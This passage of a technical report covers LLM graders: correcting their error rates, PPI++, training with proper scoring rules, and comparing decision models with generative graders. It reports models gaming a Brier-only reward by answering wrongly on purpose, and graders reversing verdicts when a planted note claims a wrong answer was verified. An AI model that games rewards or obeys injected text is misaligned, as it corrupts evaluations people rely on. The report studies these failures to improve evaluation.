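People could instead label 200 randomly chosen new answers and skip the grader. If the true share is 20%, this gives an interval of about ±6 points, less than half as wide. According to the paper, correcting a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers can beat direct labelling only if that accuracy exceeds about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are right. The *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* conference poster reports that none of the graders tested on Chatbot Arena were good enough. The correction is therefore most useful when a team can reuse one labelled set for many new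 batches.

Reuse is safe only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) shows that the correction magnifies any error in the measured rates because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. If specificity is off by 5 points, the result can be off by up to 9 points at J = 0.58 and by up to 50 points at J = 0.1.

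Comparing two models is especially risky, because a grader may judge one model's answers more accurately than the other's. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen2.5 7B on exam questions, with Mistral Large as one of the graders. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
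| Correction with the same rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting with the same rates for both models put the wrong model far ahead, with an interval that excluded the true value. Measuring J separately for each model would have revealed this problem in advance. But a shared correction can also fail when the values of J are similar. In maths they were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be due to chance, and the correction still wrongly showed Qwen ahead.

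PPI++, the most reliable method in these tests, starts from the human labels for the model in question and uses the grader only to adjust them:

Share right = share right among labelled answers + λ × (pass rate on new answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

PPI++ chooses the grader's weight, λ, to minimise the variance of the estimate, so a poor grader gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. But PPI++ needs labelled answers from each model, drawn from the same population as the new answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the basic version of this method becomes biased when the share of right answers differs between the labelled set and the new one. Teams should therefore use PPI++ if they can label a random sample of each new batch. If they have only an older labelled set, they have to rely on the grader's sensitivity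 and specificity, and should label a few new answers to check that these rates haven't changed.

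## Can a grader be trained to give calibrated scores?

Recalibration corrects a grader's scores afterwards without changing the grader. A developer can also train the grader itself to give calibrated probabilities. This works well on items like those used in training and less well on others. Most of the evidence comes from models that rate their confidence in their own answers, and only a few experiments have trained graders.

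### Why squared error rewards honesty

Suppose a batch of answers all look alike to a grader, and a share p of them contain an unsupported claim. The grader gives each one a score of q. The squared error is (1 − q)² for a bad answer and q² for a good one, so the average is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The grader's score q affects the average loss only through the term (q − p)², where p is the probability that an answer is bad, so the loss is lowest when q = p. If 70% of the answers are bad, a score of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and 0.30 for a score of 1. Losses that are lowest on average when the score equals the true probability, such as this one and the logarithmic loss, are called proper scoring rules.

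Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability p = 0.7 of being correct and the grader gives it a score of q, the average error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1 rather than q = 0.7. Training a grader on absolute error would therefore push its scores toward 0 or 1.

If the reward depends only on the verdict, the grader receives an average reward of 0.7 for answering "bad", whatever number it states. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such rewards as the dominant way to train graders that compare two answers. As explained earlier, they also favour extreme token probabilities.

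### Adding the Brier score to the reward

A model that answers questions can cheat if the reward depends only on the Brier score. It gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, states a confidence of 0, and gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues therefore kept the reward for being right and subtracted the squared error:

Reward = correct − (q − correct)², where "correct" is 1 or 0

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)². The best policy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

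The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on the HotpotQA questions described earlier, which have missing paragraphs. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Correctness AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | Correctness AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
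| Right-or-wrong reward, with confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The increase in AUROC matters more than the lower ECE, because recalibration alone could not have raised AUROC. The reward also affected calibration more than the prompt did. The model rewarded only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA when it had to analyse its uncertainty, while the model trained with the Brier score reached 0.09 without writing the analysis.

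On mathematics, the Brier reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier did just as well on ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but it required training and running a second large model.

Giving the Brier term too much weight can teach the model to give up on hard questions. If the squared error counts double, an answer with an honest confidence of p has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model gains by giving one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found this behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows its accuracy on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

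| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With the Brier score counted double | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Tan and colleagues proved which combinations of rewards remove the incentive to answer wrongly, but training can still go badly with a combination that passes their test. One of these, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, cut accuracy on the easy problems of a mathematics set from 53% to 33%. They also left out the division in GRPO that can push probabilities to the extremes. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), applies a Brier-based reward to the confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as with its prediction.

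### Training graders on their scores

These experiments used factual questions and mathematics problems, not grading. A grader that states the probability that an answer is bad can be trained on the Brier score alone. It can't game the score, because nothing it writes changes whether the answer is bad. A grader that states confidence in its own verdict also needs a reward for correct verdicts. Otherwise, when an answer is 80% likely to be bad, a verdict of "bad" with confidence 0.8 gets the same score as "good" with confidence 0.2.

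Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) tested a reward of this kind on grading in *Calibrated Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-8B to reason about two solutions to a problem and rate each from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). To avoid infinite penalties, they converted each rating v to s = 0.1 + 0.08v and rewarded the grader with log s for a right solution and log(1 − s) for a wrong one.

This conversion changes what the ratings mean. The reward is highest when s equals the true probability p, so the best rating is (p − 0.1)/0.08. A solution with a 70% chance of being right should get 7.5, and any solution with a chance of 90% or more should get 10. A user who wants a probability should therefore use s instead of dividing the rating by 10.

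Garg and colleagues chose the logarithm because they found that squared error often pushes ratings to the extremes. The derivation above shows that squared error doesn't favour extremes on average. Another possible cause is GRPO, which they used for training. GRPO had the same effect with a logarithmic reward in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

The opposite problem appeared when the team added programming tasks. Ratings clustered around 5, and many traces hit the length limit before finishing. The team doubled the limit, encouraged more varied outputs and removed the hardest problems. By the end of training, ratings of correct and incorrect solutions to 2024 AIME problems were much further apart than before. This is good evidence of better discrimination, but the main results don't include a calibration error.

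*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) used a simpler method and trained a grader on expert ratings without any reasoning. The grader, Qwen 3.6-27B, rated critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. It gave a single digit from 0 to 9, and its score was the mean of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

A grader trained only on that mean could express a rating of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The researchers instead trained it to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so that nearby digits also received some probability. The main runs used about 340 rated critiques.

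Before training, the grader greatly overrated poor critiques written by other models. On one test split, the expert had rated 58 of these critiques at 0.1 or below on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained grader gave them an average of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none of them that high. For 42 equally poor critiques written by people, the share scored at 0.9 or higher fell from 10% to zero.

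The bell curve may explain part of this drop. Near the top of the scale it can only spread downwards, so even a perfect match gives a mean below 9. A critique with the highest expert rating would score 0.94 with a standard deviation of one digit and 0.86 with two. The ranking error is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the level of the scores. It fell on all five test splits, closing about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, longer training cut it from 0.111 to 0.053.

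The improvement also held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the grader hadn't just memorised phrases. On Mandarin translations, the trained grader did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits. Longer training improved the Mandarin result on the one split where the researchers tried it.

### Decision models

In September 2026, the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Similar products soon followed from Perplexity, Cloudflare, Microsoft and others, and by late October a community index ranked 228 entries. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, describe Jev's three question types:

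- "Noul" returns the probability of "yes".
- "Choice" returns a probability for each named option.
- "Score" returns a probability for each level of an ordered scale.

A user can ask several questions about the same text in one request. In Li and colleagues' tests, Jev cost about $0.04 per 1,000 judgements, and a typical judgement took 0.15 seconds. GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort cost about $12 per 1,000 judgements and took 1.9 seconds for a typical judgement.

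Perplexity discloses more about its model than TypeSafe does. TypeSafe calls its training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*), but it hasn't released Jev's weights or the formula for the separate confidence number that Jev returns with its probabilities. Perplexity discloses the weights, base model and training data of Decider, which is a version of Qwen3.8-27B.

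Such training improved calibration in Kev-4B, a small open model built from Qwen3.5-4B-Base. Its training data consisted of public classification data, generated rules, consumer complaints and software data, with no human preferences between answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared Kev-4B with the base model, using the base model's token probabilities for the same options. Training lowered ECE from 0.204 to 0.058 and raised accuracy on LLMBar by 21.9 points. However, the base model was slightly better at picking the best of four answers, at 60.7% against 57.3%.

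### How decision models compare with generative graders

Subramanian's study, published in November 2026, tested 14 decision models and four generative graders. The generative graders stated a probability with each verdict. The table shows some of the results. ECE is pooled over several sets of answer pairs, and accuracy is measured on JudgeBench.

| Grader | ECE | JudgeBench accuracy | With a reference answer |
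|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.019 | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| DReX-Max | 0.024 | 83.7% | 91.0% |
| d1-ultra | 0.030 | 84.6% | 93.4% |
| Kev-4B | 0.058 | 66.6% | 88.0% |
| Clef | 0.132 | 76.0% | 91.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 0.056 | 70.1% | |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 0.075 | 84.4% | |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 0.038 | 93.1% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 0.087 | 94.7% | |

Four decision models had a lower ECE than every generative grader, but four others had a higher ECE than any generative grader, so a decision model is not necessarily well calibrated. The comparison with the two reasoning graders is uneven because those graders have no results on two of the main sets of pairs.

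Decision models are weakest when grading requires working out the answer. Li and colleagues found that an earlier version of Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict was evident from the text, but was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. It was also more easily misled by style, trailing GPT-6 by 13.5 points when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

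Some decision models also follow instructions hidden in the text they judge. In Subramanian's test, adding a note that claimed a wrong answer had been verified reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49% of Mercury-Decide's, but none of DReX-Max's. It reversed at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts from any of the four generative graders.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared two decision models, Jev and the Decider, with three of the cheaper language models on rubrics, using 5,003 human judgements. In 27 comparisons, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and less accurate in four, while the Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. The language models cost at least 16 times as much as either decision model.

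The language models repeated many of the decision models' confident mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Jev and all three language models also rated more harshly than people did on six of the seven rubrics with ordered levels. On essays by language learners, Jev matched the human level only 13.4% of the time, and two of the language models did little better. The Decider matched it 47.1% of the time, close to the 51.4% agreement between human raters. Such a gap between model and human ratings may come from rating conventions that the rubric doesn't state. If so, recalibrating on human ratings could correct much of it, but getting a second opinion from another model could not.

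Scores can also stay too low to use at the default threshold. Subramanian had graders read records of AI agents working on websites and judge whether each agent had caused unintended side effects. Kev-4B's probability never rose above 0.425, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged nothing. These low scores may still be calibrated, because only 19 of the 292 records contained side effects and Kev-4B could barely detect them (class AUROC 0.617). For the same reason, lowering the threshold would have helped only a little.

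### Accuracy from reasoning or calibration without it

Subramanian separated the effect of reasoning from that of model size by comparing Kev-4B with Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model built on the same base. On JudgeBench, Qwen was right 65.6% of the time without reasoning and 84.0% with it. Kev-4B reached 68.3% when it judged each answer with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Most of its shortfall therefore came from the lack of reasoning. On a laptop, however, Qwen with reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgement, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

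Higher accuracy can outweigh poor calibration even on a measure that penalises overconfidence. A grader that is right 93% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.07. A calibrated grader that states 99% confidence on half of the items and 65% on the rest is right 82% of the time. Its Brier score is worse, at ½ × 0.99 × 0.01 + ½ × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.12. The calibrated grader still has an advantage for a user who can have doubtful items checked, because its scores show which half to check, whereas the overconfident grader gives every item the same score.

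A user can get some of the benefits of both kinds of grader by having a reasoning model solve each problem once and giving its answer to the decision model as a reference. In Subramanian's tests, 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90% and 93% on JudgeBench with a reference, statistically indistinguishable from the reasoning graders. The method is cheap when the same reference is used to grade many answers. For example, picking the best of 16 answers with Jev and a reference cost about a sixteenth as much as having GPT-5.6 reason about each one. A reference helps much less when there is no single right answer. On tasks with precise formatting instructions, Kev-4B chose the best of four answers 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

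Another option is to accept one grader's confident verdicts and send the rest to a reasoning grader. Li and colleagues tested this with Jev and GPT-6 on 1,610 new pairs, using a confidence threshold fixed in advance. Jev's confidence fell below the threshold on 31% of the pairs, which went to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. In the rubric study, similar combinations beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen using the test labels.

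The difference probably comes from which mistakes the second grader makes. Passing an item on helps only if the second grader is right where the first is wrong. Reasoning helps with this on mathematics and logic, but less on essays and conversations, where the decision model and the language models disagree with human raters in the same ways.

### When the task changes

Calibration partly carries over to new tasks. Damani and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the six other datasets, while its AUROC for correctness hardly changed (0.69 and 0.68). Its confidence scores ranked answers about as well on the new datasets but matched its accuracy less closely.

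Decision models have the same problem. Freyer and colleagues gave 13 of them 1,273 medical exam questions. Among answers to which a model assigned a probability of at least 0.90, between 1.7% and 12.8% were wrong, depending on the model. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 10% of them.

The most detailed test on grading comes from a company that builds a decision model. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) had their model judge whether other models' answers were correct. They fitted Platt scaling on mathematics answers and applied it unchanged to other tasks. For the two tasks with the highest remaining error, they also refitted it on 100 labels from each.

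| Task | ECE, raw | ECE, mathematics fit | ECE, 100 labels from the task | Share right when the raw score was above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | | 94% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | | 91% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 76% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 74% |

The mathematics fit improved the decision model's calibration on all four tasks. The same procedure worsened calibration on all four for a grader that had the same base model but used ordinary token probabilities. Code was the hardest case for the decision model, probably because a model can't predict which hidden test will fail by reading a program without running it.

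Scores can also become less calibrated on harder problems within the same subject. Agnihotri and Kapoor used their scores as rewards to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics. Over the full set of training problems, the scores had an ECE of 0.074 and were slightly too low. On the problems that the small model usually failed, the scores averaged 0.28, but only 17% of its answers were right. The scores had been fitted on a set of answers of which 36% were right, and a lower base rate would produce this kind of overconfidence. The scores still ranked answers well, with a class AUROC of 0.89.

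Better calibration also made little measurable difference to the training. The small model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the decision model's scores and to 75.5% with the less calibrated token probabilities. The 1.3-point difference could be due to chance. The training method subtracts the average reward for all answers to a problem from each answer's reward, so an error that raises or lowers all their scores equally cancels out.

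Calibration has more effect when a user sets a threshold, and a few local labels help with that choice. Li and colleagues estimated the risk that a badly chosen threshold would lower the accuracy of a combination of Jev and GPT-6 by more than two points. With about 100 labels, the risk was about 45% if they used the threshold that looked best on those labels, and about 5% if they chose it by a cautious lower estimate of accuracy. On two new tasks where Jev was 14 points behind GPT-6, the cautious rule sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the cost.
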